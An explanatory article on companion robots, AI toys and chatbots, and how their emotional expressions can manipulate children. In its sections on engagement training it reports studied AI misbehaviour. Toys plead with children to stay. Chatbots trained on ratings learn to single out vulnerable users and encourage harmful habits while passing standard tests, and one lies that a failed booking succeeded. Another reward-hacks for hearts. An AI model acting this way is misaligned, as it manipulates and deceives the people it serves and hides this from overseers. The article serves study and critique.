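# Emotional Manipulation and Subliminal Influence by Companion Robots and AI, Especially of Children

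## Companion robots, AI toys and chatbots that show feelings

Companion robots, AI toys and AI companions are consumer products that keep people company. A companion robot is a physical robot that people buy or lease mainly for its company rather than to do a task. An AI toy uses a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to hold open-ended conversations with a child. An AI companion is a chatbot, usually a phone app, that offers an ongoing friendship, romance or other personal relationship. Makers design all three to produce emotional expression, which here means words, voice, face, light or movement that people read as a sign of feeling, whether or not the product feels anything. People respond to it, and the dispute is about when this becomes manipulation, especially of children.

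### What is on sale

ElliQ, a tabletop robot from the Israeli company Intuition Robotics, looks like a small lamp with a swivelling head beside a touch screen. It starts conversations, unlike a smart speaker, which waits for a command. It lights up and speaks when its owner enters the room, suggests stretching exercises and gives reminders about medication, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Forget Gen Z*. Many of its users are in their seventies and eighties. An 88-year-old widower told the reporter that he felt like a dummy when he first talked to it, but that it came to feel like somebody was living with him. ElliQ gave him this sense of company without having a face. AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health* describes how it swivels, nods and lights up.

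LOVOT, from the Japanese firm Groove X, also doesn't speak a human language. It comes when its owner calls its name, recognises who is talking to it and answers in a wordless voice that its software generates on the spot. According to its home page, LOVOT's purpose is "to be loved by you".

The Chinese company UBTech launched the U1, an expensive line of lifelike humanoids, on 30 June 2026. Prices range from 119,800 yuan for a robotic torso to 990,000 yuan (about $146,000) for the top models, and the full-sized versions have visible pores and fingerprints, according to The Express Tribune's *China's UBTech launches AI-powered lifelike companion robots* (2026). UBTech reports 13,361 orders. It restricts the robots to adult buyers and users, according to Global Times' *Chinese tech firm unveils ‘robot companion,’ sparking debate* (2026). Digital Journal's *Chinese firm sells hyper-real, 'always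 loyal' humanoid robots* (2026) reports the promise that such a robot "will love you unconditionally".

AI toys are smaller, cheaper and softer than companion robots. Miko 3 is a plastic robot for children aged 5 to 10, and its maker's tagline is "Built to be your new best friend" (Veltman, 2025, *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*). Curio's Gabbo is a cube-shaped plush toy with large eyes and no screen. The GoLabs AI Panda is a $120 stuffed animal, one of seven chatbot toys that the U.S. PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested for its 2026 safety report (Daily Voice, 2026, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*). Some products are both robots and toys, such as Loona, a wheeled robot pet that uses OpenAI's technology and is sold in the toy market.

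The best-known AI companions are Replika and Character.AI, with PolyBuzz and Chai among their rivals. Appfigures, a firm that tracks app stores, defines AI companion apps as those in which users talk with synthetic personalities, some premade and some created by users. BusinessGhana's *AI companion apps on track* reports that Appfigures counted 220 million downloads worldwide by July 2025, 60 million of them in the first half of that year. Character.AI began withdrawing open-ended chat from users under 18 in November 2025, according to the market-research firm Sacra.

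### How the makers earn money

Few of these products are sold for a single payment. Romi, a Japanese talking robot about 11 centimetres tall, is listed at 98,780 yen plus 1,958 yen a month. ElliQ's order page offers only a lease, at $39 to $59 a month depending on contract length, plus an initial $249. Some public bodies, including New York's Office for the Aging, run programmes that provide the device free to older people.

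LOVOT also carries a monthly fee. An owner may cancel at any time without a penalty, but the robot then stops moving and the company deletes its memories, according to LOVOT's *Frequently asked questions before purchase*. A cheaper "pause plan" preserves the memories for a set period. A fee of this kind has an ordinary commercial reason, since repairs, software updates and servers cost money for as long as the product runs. But an owner who has grown fond of the robot may find it harder to cancel than an ordinary subscription.

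Toy makers use a wider mix. Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews media for families, tested Miko 3, Curio's Grem and a toy called Bondu with accounts set to ages 6 to 13. Its *AI Risk Assessment* (2026) describes toys that require a credit card before first use, virtual coins and gems that encourage in-app purchases, and video behind a paywall. Some companies advertise an always-available friend and cap free use at 30 hours a month. Some also share the data they collect with third parties, for advertising and other purposes. The reviewers conclude that the business depends on children forming bonds that make it hard to stop using the toys. This is a plausible inference from the products' features and prices, but these alone can't show what a company intended or measured.

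How a maker earns its money also affects whether it gains from longer use. A maker that charges a flat monthly fee earns money when the family renews, and each extra hour of conversation adds to its computing costs. A maker that caps free hours, runs a shop inside the app or has an advertising partner earns more when the child plays more. Engagement optimisation, choosing or training a system's behaviour by how long or how often people use it, is most profitable in the second case. It can still be profitable under a flat fee if heavy users are the ones who renew.

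Most AI companions offer basic chat for free and charge for extras. Character.AI's subscription costs $9.99 a month and includes faster responses. According to Sacra's *Freemium Reach versus Subscription Revenue*, Replika's help pages present the subscription as the way to unlock voice calls, roleplay and "relationship modes". Replika's customers are therefore paying partly for the relationship itself. By mid-2025, consumers had spent a modest $221 million in total on companion apps, or about a dollar per download, according to Appfigures, and a tenth of the apps took 89% of the revenue.

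Nearly half of the parents in a national American poll had bought an AI toy or considered it, according to Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026). Seventy per cent rated help with learning as extremely or very important. Only 22% wanted the toy to be a companion, and 56% said they did not. Some sellers' listings match these preferences. KQED's *Amazon Unlists Most AI Chatbot Toys Over Child Safety Concerns* found toys on Amazon "for kids ages 3 and up", some of which sellers marketed as learning toys or as an alternative to screens.

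Many of those listings are now gone. At the start of December 2026, Amazon removed toys from Miko, Curio, GoLabs and several other brands, according to the advocacy group Fairplay, as reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Amazon continued to sell AI companions for adults. Temporary bans on the sale of certain AI toys take effect in California and New York early in 2027.

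### From virtual pets to language models

The ancestor of these products was Bandai's Tamagotchi, which went on sale in Japan in 1996. It was a plastic egg with a postage-stamp-sized screen that showed a pet made of a few pixels. It beeped when the pet needed food or attention, and the pet died if its owner neglected it. Even so crude a display led children to carry the toy to school to keep the pet alive.

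Robots with bodies followed. Sony released the robot dog Aibo in 1999, and Japanese engineers developed Paro, a furry robot shaped like a baby harp seal, which nursing homes use with dementia patients. Some Aibo owners have held funerals for dogs that could no longer be repaired, according to techyes (2018). The same article contrasts these successes with Jibo and Kuri, two home robots that failed, perhaps in part because buyers expected them to be useful. People don't expect housework from a cat, or from a robot they buy in order to love it. LOVOT, which went on sale in 2019, was designed entirely for that purpose.

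Designers decided in advance what all these machines could express. They drew the Tamagotchi's faces and programmed the dog's movements. A talking doll of the same period played scripted lines that an actor had recorded. A product that uses a language model can say things that nobody wrote in advance.

A language model is a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text which words tend to follow which. Given the beginning of a text, it calculates how likely each possible next word (or piece of a word) is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the reply is complete. Developers then train the model further so that its replies suit a conversation, and the company that builds a product on it adds written instructions, for example to play a cheerful friend who talks to five-year-olds. In a typical toy, a microphone picks up the child's voice, software turns the speech into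 text and sends it over the internet to the model, and a synthetic voice reads out the reply. No one at the toy company has written that reply or seen it beforehand, though the company can make some kinds of reply more likely and filter out others.

A toy company doesn't need to build its own AI model. According to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, PIRG reported in March 2026 that more than 20 toys ran on OpenAI's models. Others used Google's Gemini, although Google's terms rule out products for under-18s. PIRG's researchers made simulated teddy-bear chatbots on three major platforms, each in under 15 minutes. With the technology this easy to obtain, virtual pets have returned in a new form. Sweekar, a recent Tamagotchi-like device, starts with baby-like sounds and progresses to fluent dialogue.

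### Showing an emotion and having one

Showing an emotion is separate from having one, in machines as well as in people. An actor can weep on stage without grief, and grieving people can hide what they feel. The emotional displays of a Tamagotchi and a language model can both be explained without feelings. The Tamagotchi's unhappy face appeared when a number in its memory fell too low, and a language model can produce "I'll miss you" at the end of a conversation because people have written those words at the end of many conversations.

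Philosophers dispute whether a machine could ever have feelings, and a toy's own words can't settle the question, since the toy could produce the same words whether or not it had feelings. Common Sense Media firmly holds that today's toys have no feelings and do not care about the child, and warns that children aged five and under may believe otherwise.

Marketing tends to blur the distinction. LOVOT's makers write that its voice follows "its internal state (its feelings)". The software does track some internal quantities, and the voice varies with them, but the engineering doesn't support calling them feelings. UBTech advertises a system that it says identifies more than 20 human emotions with over 90% accuracy. Even if that figure is right, it measures only how well the system recognizes the customer's feelings. A machine could do that very well, and respond with a convincing show of sympathy,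 without feeling anything itself.

### Three toys at bedtime

In a hypothetical scene, a child in bed tells a toy that playtime is over. The scene has three versions, each with a different toy, but the toys look alike, have similar prices and use the same language model.

Toy A says goodnight and shows a sleepy face. If anyone asks about the face, the toy explains that it is a signal made by a machine.

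Toy B says that it will be very sad if the child goes.

Toy C says an ordinary goodnight, in a voice that its maker has tuned without the child or parent noticing. The maker tried small changes to the pitch and pace and kept the version that children went on playing with longest.

Toy A resembles a proposal more than a product. Jenny Gibson, a Cambridge professor who co-led a study of young children playing with Gabbo, suggested that a toy might answer a child's "I love you" by saying "I'm just a toy and a bot", and add that it has no feelings like the child's. She told Dezeen (*AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*) that families would have to try such a reply first. Toy B is close to toys already on the market. FlowingData (2025) quotes PIRG's finding that two of the toys it tested sometimes discouraged testers from leaving. Toy C is much harder to match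 with a real product, because a tester would hear a normal voice saying a normal thing. The evidence would have to come from the maker's records of what it changed and why.

Whether people notice an influence may not settle which of the three toys does something wrong. A parent who hears a toy plead can take it away or explain to the child that it is only a machine, but no one can object to an influence they don't know about. If being noticed were the test, only Toy C would fail it. Yet Toy B works only because the child notices what it says, and a child who missed the sentence would simply go to sleep. If it is wrong to tell a small child that a toy will be sad, the fault must lie in something else, such as the falsehood or the pressure, and Toy C's goodnight contains no false statement. Unnoticed influence isn't always suspect either. If the maker of Toy C had tuned the voice in the same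 hidden way so that children fell asleep sooner, the family would be just as unaware, and many parents would be grateful.

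## How machines produce emotional expression

When a toy tells a child "I'll be sad", an engineer may have written the line, or a language model may have generated it. The model's training may also have favoured such lines because children stayed longer when they heard them. The child hears the same sentence in each case, but the toy's maker would have to explain it to a parent differently.

### Emotion systems designed by hand

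Kismet is a robot head that Cynthia Breazeal built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1990s. It has movable eyelids, eyebrows, lips and ears, and it babbles instead of talking. *Emotion and sociable humanoid robots* (Breazeal, 2003) describes its software in enough detail to follow one event from the cameras to the face. Breazeal puts "emotion" in quotation marks when she applies it to the robot, because she means it as an analogy.

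When someone shakes a toy right in front of Kismet, the cameras register its colour, size, motion and distance, and the software uses these to classify it. A toy that moves gently at a moderate distance counts as desired if the robot is seeking toys, and as undesired if it is seeking people. A toy that comes too close and too fast counts as threatening.

The software then appraises the event by scoring what it implies for the robot's goals. It gives the event three scores, each between −1250 and +1250: arousal (how stimulating the event is), valence (how favourable it is) and stance (whether the robot should approach or retreat). A threatening toy gets an arousal of 1200, a valence of −1000 and a stance of −1000. Breazeal's team chose these values by hand.

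Each emotion corresponds to a region in the space defined by these three numbers. Fear has high arousal, negative valence and a withdrawing stance. Anger also has high arousal and negative valence, but an approaching stance. Breazeal added stance partly because arousal and valence alone barely distinguish fear from anger. The threatening toy matches fear on all three numbers, so the fear process becomes active. Its strength is the closeness of the match, plus a fixed offset that makes some emotions easier to trigger, plus a persistence bonus that keeps the robot from switching rapidly between states, minus a decay that returns the robot to normal within seconds. The robot selects the emotion with the highest total.

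An earlier version of Kismet's emotion system averaged everything affecting the robot. When Kismet was "tired", a threatening toy didn't make it show fear, because tiredness lowered its arousal, the toy raised it, and the average came out neutral. Breazeal fixed this by having each emotion process use only the inputs relevant to it.

The winning numbers also determine the facial expression. Kismet has a stored pose for each end of each scale, and the software blends them. An arousal of 1200 lies 98% of the way up its scale, because (1200 + 1250) / 2500 = 0.98. Valence and stance lie 10% of the way up theirs. If the blend changes evenly along each scale, the arousal part of the expression is 98% the wide-eyed, surprised pose and 2% the tired one, while the valence and stance parts are 90% unhappy and 90% stern. Close to the fear region, a special pose with grimacing lips replaces some of the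 stern one. The head also shrinks back.

As activation rises, Kismet shows a fearful face before it turns away and closes its eyes, so the person gets a warning and usually backs off. Other expressions also serve to change what people do. For example, Kismet looks sorrowful when it has gone a long time without a toy, and Breazeal writes that this look "is intended to elicit attentive acts from the human".

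In one study, five women praised, soothed and scolded the robot. Several of those who scolded it reported a strong emotional reaction when its face fell. They looked at the experimenter in anguish and said they felt "terrible" or "guilty". They were reacting to software that had only assigned a negative valence and a low arousal to a scolding tone of voice, and an engineer can inspect every number in such a system.

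### How well people read simple robots

To test whether people recognised Kismet's expressions, Breazeal showed photographs of its face to 17 people, 12 of them children, and asked them to choose from ten labels. Random guessing would be right 10% of the time. They recognised sorrow 83% of the time but fear only 47%. Seven people then watched video clips in which the robot also moved its body. They chose from seven labels and were right 78% of the time on average. With seven viewers, one person's answer changes a score by 14 points, so these figures are rough.

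A robot without a face conveys emotion less clearly. In *Optimizing Multimodal Emotion Expression for an Appearance-Constrained Robot*, Koppers (2025) removed the eye-like sensor from a small wheeled classroom robot and tuned its lights, movements and beeps to express four emotions. In an online test, 47 people watched videos of the robot, some with sound and some without, and chose from twelve labels, so a guess had an 8.3% chance of being right. With sound, half recognised anger, a quarter fear, a quarter sadness and a fifth joy. Without sound, only 7.4% recognised fear, no better than guessing. Many of the people who missed joy chose "enthusiasm", which suggests that the general tone came across better than the particular emotion.

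Context can make up for a robot's limited body. In *Does a "robot dog" need legs, ears, and tail?*, Lakatos, Holthaus and colleagues had 111 children aged 7 to 10 watch two animal-like robots ask a researcher for a ball, play with it and lose it again. When the robot got the ball, 89% of children described one robot as happy or excited, and 88% described the other that way. Guessing would have produced 40%, since those were two of the five possible answers. The children had also just seen the robot get what it seemed to want. When the researcher took the ball away, more children saw sadness in Miro-E, which can droop its ears and tail, than in the Unitree Go1, which has neither and lay down in a corner. Bedtime gives a toy's expressions similar context, because the child knows that playtime is ending.

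### How a language-model companion comes to sound fond

Much of a chatbot's personality comes from the company's written instructions, which the user doesn't see. If they begin "You are Pip, a cheerful bear who loves hearing about the child's day", affectionate replies become likely. Adding "Pip is sad when friends leave" could be enough to make Pip plead with the child to stay at bedtime. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes each character on the Chai app as a chatbot with instructions to respond as a particular character in a particular situation.

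The text a model learns from also affects how it expresses emotion. Irvine and colleagues, most of whom worked at Chai Research, the company behind the app, found that training on ordinary conversations made their model bland, so they trained it further on novels and other literature.

Developers also train chatbots on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts its own method with the usual one, in which paid annotators judge replies according to written guidelines. Developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a second program that scores replies, and then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. In a common version, the difference between two replies' scores gives the probability that annotators would prefer one to the other. Equal scores mean that they would split evenly, and a lead of 1.3 means that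 they would prefer the higher-scoring reply about 79% of the time.

If annotators tend to like warmth, a chatbot can become warmer in this way without being instructed to. It can also become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. *Ask ChatGPT* (2025) identifies this stage as the likely origin of sycophancy, because both people and reward models sometimes rate a flattering answer above a true one.

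Memory makes the fondness seem personal. Talking to a model doesn't normally change it, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at a time. An app that "remembers" a child's hamster, Biscuit, typically keeps a note outside the model, finds the note when it seems relevant and adds it to the hidden text before the next reply. The toy can then ask how Biscuit is doing, which sounds like concern. The company can look up, correct or delete the note that prompted the question.

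A synthetic voice adds emotion that isn't in the words. "Goodnight, then" can sound peaceful or hurt, and a parent who reads the transcript won't see the difference. Speech software learns from recordings how pitch, pace, loudness and pauses vary with a speaker's manner. A developer can specify a manner, such as "gentle" or "excited", or let the software infer one from the sentence. Some newer models produce speech directly, without generating text first. It is a separate, empirical question whether vocal changes too small for anyone to notice affect what people do.

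Some products also try to recognise the user's emotion and respond to it. A language model can infer a good deal from the words alone. For faces and voices, developers generally train a program to sort them into categories such as happy, sad or angry. *Advancing Emotionally Aware Child–Robot Interaction with Biophysical Data and Insight-Driven Affective Computing* (Faria, Godkin and da Silva Ayrosa, 2025) describes a system of this kind, tested with children and NAO, a small humanoid robot. On stored datasets the system classified 92% of facial expressions and 98% of speech samples correctly. In live sessions these figures fell to 85% and 83%, so the error rate for speech was about eight times higher than on the stored data. An advertised accuracy such as UBTech's "over 90%" therefore means little without the conditions of the test. Even a correct classification only matches the label that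 somebody gave to a face or voice, which may differ from what the child feels, since a child can smile while unhappy.

### Training for engagement

Developers can optimise a chatbot for engagement with the same methods they use for preference training, but with a reward based on users' behaviour. A reward model predicts whether the user will answer, return the next day or press a heart button, and the chatbot learns to produce replies that the model rates as likely to get these reactions.

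Developers usually hold this process back. A model that maximises its score without restraint can collapse onto a few odd replies that exploit the reward model's mistakes, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. So they subtract a penalty that grows as the trained model moves away from the original one. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives:

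π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y) / β) / Z(x)

- x is the conversation so far, and y is one possible reply to it.
- π_ref(y|x) is the reply's original share, meaning how often the model gave reply y in situation x before this training.
- π(y|x) is its share after the training.
- r(x,y) is the reward for the reply.
- β (beta) is the strength of the penalty. A large β keeps the model close to the original, and a small one lets the reward dominate.
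- exp is the exponential function, the number 2.718... raised to the power in the brackets.
- Z(x) is the sum of π_ref × exp(r / β) over all possible replies. Dividing by it makes the shares add up to 100%.

In an invented example, a chatbot can answer a goodbye in only two ways. Before training, it says "Goodnight, sleep well" 99% of the time and "Please don't go, I'll be so sad" 1% of the time. The plea gets 1.3 more reward than the goodnight. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the plea by exp(1.3), or about 3.7, so they rise from 1 to 99 to 3.7 to 99, and the chatbot pleads in about 4% of goodbyes. With β = 0.25, the multiplier is exp(5.2), or about 181. The odds become 181 to 99, and the chatbot pleads in about 65% of goodbyes. With β = 0.1, it would plead almost every time.

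The developers chose a reward and a value for β. Nobody wrote the plea or intended it, but training turned it from a rare reply into the usual one. The reward advantage of 1.3 is modest, since a reply with that lead would win 79% of comparisons with another reply. The plea can gain such an advantage if people who hear it are more likely to send another message, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tests whether they are.

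Under the formula, a reply whose original share is exactly zero stays at zero, so the training can only amplify what the model might have said anyway. This limit offers little protection, because a model trained on a great many novels and love letters can already produce emotional replies. Real training methods also only approximate the formula, and their results can differ noticeably from it.

### Evidence from Chai to 2026

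At Chai in 2023, Irvine and colleagues trained a reward model on users' conversations, counting a reply as engaging if the user kept talking after it. Without retraining the chatbot, they had it draft four replies each time, and the app sent the one with the highest score. Conversations became up to 70% longer in live tests.

Even simply picking the highest-scoring of several drafts can make a rare plea more common. If 1% of drafts plead with the user to stay, and those drafts always score highest, the user sees a plea in 3.9% of goodbyes when the app picks from four drafts and in 15% when it picks from sixteen.

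Irvine and colleagues then compared three reward models over 30 days, each with its own group of new users. One predicted whether the user would carry on talking, another predicted whether the user would accept the reply rather than press "retry" for a different one, and the third predicted both together. The changes are relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
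|---|---|---|
| User carries on talking | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User doesn't press "retry" | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

The reward that lengthened conversations the most was the least effective at bringing people back. A company that wants subscribers to renew may therefore have a commercial reason not to optimize only for longer conversations. Irvine and colleagues reasonably assumed that people talk longer when they find the replies captivating. But people may also talk longer because they find it hard to leave, and none of these measures distinguishes between the two reasons.

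In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues took a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely and trained it further, over several rounds, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The ratings came from simulated users, played by another language model. Some of them asked the chatbot to support a harmful habit, such as drug use, and gave good ratings when it did. Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging these users.

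In a further test, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded this kind of encouragement. The chatbot learned to identify them from cues in their background descriptions and encouraged their harmful habits, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this chatbot and the original model.

The remedies had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples did little, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Filtering out harmful conversations before each round worked better in some settings. In a booking task, however, the chatbot trained without the filter learned to lie that a failed booking had succeeded, and adding the filter stopped the lying but led the chatbot to talk users out of their trips instead.

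No real people took part in the study, and Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings was unrealistic. The study is good evidence that a model trained on ratings can learn to find and exploit a weakness in users, if one exists. It can't show how many real users have such a weakness, or whether a commercial model would have encountered enough of them to learn to exploit it.

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a reward model to predict when someone would put a heart on a reply from Meta's AI chatbot, which happens to about one message in a thousand. They then trained versions of the chatbot to earn hearts as well as rewards for helpfulness and safety, giving hearts a different weight in each version. They tested each version with real users on at least a million prompts. The version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28% more of them. Its tone also became more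 "positive and bubbly", while its helpfulness and safety scores fell. Safety fell because users seldom put a heart on a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse.

The chatbot also started saying goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so training on hearts reinforced lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!". Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, because the repeated lines inflated the number of hearts. As with the plea in the invented example, nobody had programmed this habit. Rewarding the user's next message instead would favour whatever delays a farewell. Han and colleagues list continued conversation and next-day return among the signals that a developer could use in place of hearts.

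A company can also optimise engagement without putting it into the reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes commercial character chatbots whose developers test every model update on randomly chosen users. They judge each update mainly by how much it increases "engagement breadth", which is how regularly users engage, and "engagement depth", which is how much they engage when they do. If a team keeps the versions that do well on these measures, it also keeps any emotional habits that helped. The same test would work for a new voice or a reworded persona.

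### What the makers can explain

Kismet's frightened expression has a complete explanation. When a toy came too close, the software scored it at 1200, −1000 and −1000, and these scores produced the expression, which was meant to make people back off. Breazeal could demonstrate this by changing one of the numbers and showing that the expression changed too.

The maker of a language-model toy can explain less, though more than it might admit. It can show a parent the persona instructions, the stored notes and the voice setting. If the toy stops pleading when the line about being sad is deleted, the company has found a cause. If there is no such line, the cause lies in the model's training, and the company usually can't trace a particular sentence back through it. Asking the toy doesn't help, because its answer is only more generated text. When Williams and colleagues had their trained models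 write out their reasoning before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice by citing the user's well-being, although the training had rewarded only good ratings.

If engagement optimisation makes a toy plead often, it is because people who heard pleas kept talking. This explanation has to cover many conversations together, and the maker can give it only if it has kept the original model and a record of what it rewarded. It could then generate a few thousand goodbyes from both the original and optimised models and count the pleas, which would be enough to detect a rise from 1% to 65%, or even to 4%. Without this comparison, the maker couldn't explain to a parent why their child hears the plea every night, even if it could truthfully say that nobody intended it.

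## Open and explainable expression

An expression can be open to one person and not to another, because openness depends on what each person knows. A maker with good records may know exactly why its toy pleads at bedtime, but this doesn't help a family that is never told. Similarly, an engineer may understand why a toy makes a sad face when the child looking at it doesn't.

### Four things a person may know

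A person can know, or fail to know, four separate things about an emotional expression:

- The signal: that the product has just given an emotional signal. Someone who misses a slight drop in a toy's voice doesn't know this.
- The source: that a machine gave the signal.
- The cause: what made the expression appear at this moment. For Kismet's frightened face, the cause was a toy that came too close.
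- The purpose: the effect for which somebody chose or kept the expression. If a company's training or testing favoured sad goodbyes because children then played longer, longer play is their purpose in this sense, even if nobody planned it.

An expression is fully open to someone who knows all four. It is explainable if the maker can give a true account of its cause and purpose in words the user understands. An expression can be explainable without being open, for example when the account is in a document that parents never read.

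People can know the source of an emotional expression but misunderstand its cause. For example, a child may know that a toy is a robot but think it looks sad because it feels sad. Adults can make similar mistakes. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes users who know that a chatbot is programmed and still attribute intentions to it. A toy that discloses that it is a robot may therefore still conceal that its sad expression was selected to prolong play. An online sales assistant can have the opposite fault if it makes its purpose obvious but lets customers think it is a person.

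Toy A shows a sleepy face and explains on request that a machine made the expression, so it meets the criteria for signal and source. It meets those for cause and purpose only if it can also say truthfully why the face appears at bedtime and what it is for. The child notices Toy B's plea and may well know that a machine made it, but the toy falsely gives sadness as the cause and states no purpose. Toy C fails on signal, cause and purpose because the family doesn't know about the tuned voice.

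These conditions are stricter than a common test of transparency, which is to ask people how transparent a robot seems. *Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a questionnaire of this kind and finds three components: explainability, legibility and predictability. A robot that gave a plausible but false explanation could score well on the questionnaire.

### Explanations for a child, a parent and an auditor

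A child at bedtime can follow about two sentences of explanation, such as "I make this face to show that playtime is over. I'm a toy, so I don't get sleepy." To decide whether to keep the toy, a parent needs to know whether the company chose the toy's expressions by how long children played, and whether the expressions can be turned off. Neither the child nor the parent can check what they are told. To check the company's claims, an outside auditor needs the persona instructions, the results of tests on different versions and a large sample of the toy's goodbyes. An explanation that satisfies the auditor doesn't make the expression open to the child, and a parent who has read it may not be in the room when the toy pleads with the child.

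Designers sometimes build openness into a robot's body. *On the Design and Development of a Tabletop Robot*, by Andreanidis, Bergsten and fellow engineers at KTH in Stockholm, describes an egg-shaped robot for children that opens to show its face and arms. When the robot is closed, the shell hides its camera, so a child can see that it isn't recording. The designers also wanted children to be able to find out why the robot acted as it did. They tested its emotional poses, motor temperatures and noise, but not whether any child understood the robot.

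### Showing people what a robot is doing

In *Improving Robot Transparency*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017) tested whether people understand a robot better when they can see its decisions. Their robot, R5, was a small tracked vehicle that searched a pen for people. Six drives competed to control it, including roaming, avoiding obstacles and detecting humans. When R5 sensed body heat, it moved about and flashed coloured lights to get the person to move in front of its sensor, which confirmed that somebody was there. An onlooker could easily mistake the lights for a greeting. A display showed the drives as labelled boxes and highlighted the active ones.

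In the first experiment, 45 people watched a video of R5, about half of them with the display. In the second, 55 adults watched the real robot at a science centre in Bristol, with the display on at some times and off at others. People described what the robot was doing, and the researchers scored their descriptions from 0 to 6. The display raised the average score from 1.86 to 3.39 for the video and from 1.89 to 3.52 for the real robot.

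People with the display understood R5 better, but they were also more likely to believe the robot was "thinking". Among those who watched the video, 65% of people with the display believed this, compared with 36% of people without it. The difference was smaller at the science centre, where it could easily be due to chance. Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to have the opposite effect, and suggest the result arose because people were surprised by how many steps the robot needed to get around a room.

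The understanding was also not very good. A score of 3.52 out of 6 is 59%, and Wortham's 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, reports that none of the experiments produced a better one. Wortham and Rogers's *The Muttering Robot* found that a robot that spoke its decisions aloud improved understanding about as much as the display did. But the thesis adds that speech made people who watched on video much more confident that they understood the robot, and Wortham suggests that talking robots may deceive us more easily than silent ones. A bee-like cover made the robot more likeable and drew attention away from the display. These results come from adults watching a robot that wasn't built as a companion, but AI toys also talk and have appealing covers.

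### Robots that give children reasons

A robot can also explain itself in words. *Personalised Self-Explanation by Robots* (Kaptein, Broekens and colleagues, 2017) examined two kinds of explanation with children and adults. One kind cites the robot's goal, such as "I want you to practise", which is closer to a purpose. The other cites a belief, such as "You haven't practised today", which is closer to a cause. But a robot's goal in a conversation can differ from its maker's purpose. "I want to play with you" may accurately describe what the software is set to do, while leaving out that the company profits from longer play.

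Explanations may also make children less compliant. Kaptein's 2020 thesis, *Explaining Robot Behaviour*, reports that children sometimes follow a robot's task suggestions more often when it gives no explanation. TU Delft's course page *Types of explanations* lists three possible reasons: the children may skip long explanations and pick any task, they may feel they already know what the task teaches, or the explanation may make them stubborn. This is a drawback of openness if the task is good for the child. But if the robot is suggesting another half hour of play, a child who hears the reason and refuses has used the explanation well, and the company has a motive to leave it out.

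Kaptein also argues that robots must be able to use emotion words in their explanations. Whether this makes them more open depends on the wording. "I show a sad face when you lose" gives a true cause of the expression, but "I'm sad because you lost" repeats the claim that the robot is sad, which is what needs explaining.

### Telling children that a robot has no feelings

Three earlier studies had found that telling children about a robot's mechanical nature, or showing them how it worked, barely changed how they saw it. One reason may be that children believe a robot can think and feel even though people built it and control it. So van Straten, Peter and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency about a Robot's Lack of Human Psychological Capacities*, told children specifically which mental abilities the robot lacked.

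The study included 144 children aged 8 and 9 at six Dutch primary schools. Each child spent about 12 minutes with NAO, which chatted, mimed sports for the child to guess, told a story and danced. An experimenter interrupted 14 times. To half of the children, chosen at random, she explained that NAO had no favourite things, couldn't be happy or sad and didn't care if it lost a game. To the other half she made unrelated remarks of the same length, on topics such as fairy tales and football. The robot said the same things to both groups and never claimed to have feelings. The children then rated it on scales from 1 to 5.

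| Average rating | Unrelated remarks | Told what NAO lacks |
|---|---|---|
| NAO is alive | 2.95 | 1.79 |
| NAO thinks, chooses and has emotions | 3.53 | 1.60 |
| NAO is like a person (broader questions) | 3.53 | 2.22 |
| Being with NAO felt like being with a person | 3.78 | 3.46 |
| NAO is like me | 2.74 | 1.89 |
| Trust in NAO | 4.33 | 3.89 |
| Closeness to NAO | 3.89 | 3.75 |

All of these differences except the one in closeness were statistically significant. The largest drop is partly a result of the study's design, since the children rated almost the same statements they had just heard the experimenter deny. The broader questions are a better test, and the drop there is still large. The children saw NAO very differently and trusted it somewhat less, but they continued to call it a friend.

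The result for closeness is less certain than it looks. Given the number of children and the spread of their answers, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a drop of about 0.4 points, nearly as large as the drop in trust, to a rise of 0.1.

*Transparent robots* (2023), a larger experiment from the same Amsterdam research school, did find a drop. In it, 276 children aged 8 to 10 met a robot, which told some of them that it was a machine without human mental capacities. Those children felt less close to the robot and trusted it less, and this went together with seeing it as less human. The result may differ because the sample was larger, or because the children were told by the robot rather than by an adult. A child may find it harder to keep liking a robot after it says that it can't like anyone than after an adult makes dry remarks about it.

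Even in the open version of the 2020 experiment, the children weren't told that an assistant was controlling NAO from a distance, and most didn't notice. *The wizard and I* (2022) tested how knowing about a human operator affects children. It involved 168 children aged 7 to 10, some of whom also heard the robot describe itself. Children who knew about the operator saw the robot as less autonomous and less human, and those who heard the self-description saw it as less like themselves. Neither kind of information changed how close the children felt to the robot or how much they trusted it.

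Another problem in applying these results to AI toys is that the experimenter in the 2020 study could demonstrate that her disclosure was true. She asked the child to give NAO an unexpected answer, "pizza", and it couldn't respond properly. She turned it to face away, and it carried on as if nothing had happened. A toy with a language model would have been able to respond to "pizza". Its conversation would keep contradicting the disclosure, so the effect could well be weaker.

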